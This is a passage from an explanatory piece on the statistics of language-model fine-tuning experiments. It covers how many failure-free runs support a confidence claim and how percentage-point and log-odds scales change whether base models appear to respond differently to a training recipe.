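$$(1-\varepsilon)^N$$

A recipe that fails 10% of the time would succeed 22 times in a row with a probability just under 10%. It therefore takes 22 runs without a failure to claim with 90% confidence that a recipe fails less than 10% of the time, and 59 to claim with 95% confidence that it fails less than 5% of the time. Five runs without a failure are compatible, at 90% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 37%. All these runs repeat only the fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the recipe would fail as often on a model from a second pretraining run of Mistral.

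### Points or log-odds

Even with enough runs, whether two base models respond differently to a recipe can depend on the units. Suppose a recipe takes base A from 50% to 60% and base B from 85% to 95%. Both gain 10 points, so in percentage points there is no interaction. But A lost only a fifth of its errors and B lost two thirds. The log-odds scale, which statisticians often use for percentages, takes account of this. For a proportion $p$ it is

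$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On this scale, A gains about 0.4 and B about 1.2, so B responded three times as strongly. If B had also gained 0.4, it would have ended at about 89.5%, and its gain in points would have been less than half of A's.

In other fields, too, whether an interaction appears can depend on the scale used to measure the outcome. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* gives the example of a treatment that raises the outcome from 5 to 10 in one group and from 15 to 20 in another. The increase is 5 in both groups, but the outcome doubles in the first and rises by a third in the second. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a study of why repeated statements seem truer, points out that a nonlinear transformation can remove some interactions.

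Some of the results above depend on the scale used to measure improvement. In DeepSeek's distillation of R1, Llama 3.1 8B gained more than twice as many points on MATH-500 as Qwen2.5-Math 7B, but both models eliminated about the same share of their errors. In log-odds, Llama gained 3.4 and Qwen 2.2. A reader could reasonably conclude either that the distillation data worked much better on Llama or that it worked about as well on both.

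The best scale for measuring gains depends on the purpose. Percentage points show how many more questions out of a hundred the model answers correctly after training, which is usually what a user cares about. Log-odds are better for comparing models that start far apart, because they give more weight to each point gained near 100%. Reporting the scores before and after training, not just the gains, lets readers calculate both.

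Some interactions remain under any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a genetics paper on how the effects of genes depend on the environment, gives the example of a gene that increases a trait in one environment and decreases it in another. The invented table of base models and recipes has the same kind of interaction, since recipe 1 beats recipe 2 on base A and loses to it on base B. The final-window branches of OLMo 2 also crossed, with the web branch slightly ahead in refusals before DPO and behind after it.

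Such a reversal still has to be larger than the random variation between training runs. DPO had opposite effects on the reasoning scores of Llama 2 and Llama 3 regardless of the scale, but both effects were small, and either could change sign if someone repeated the training.
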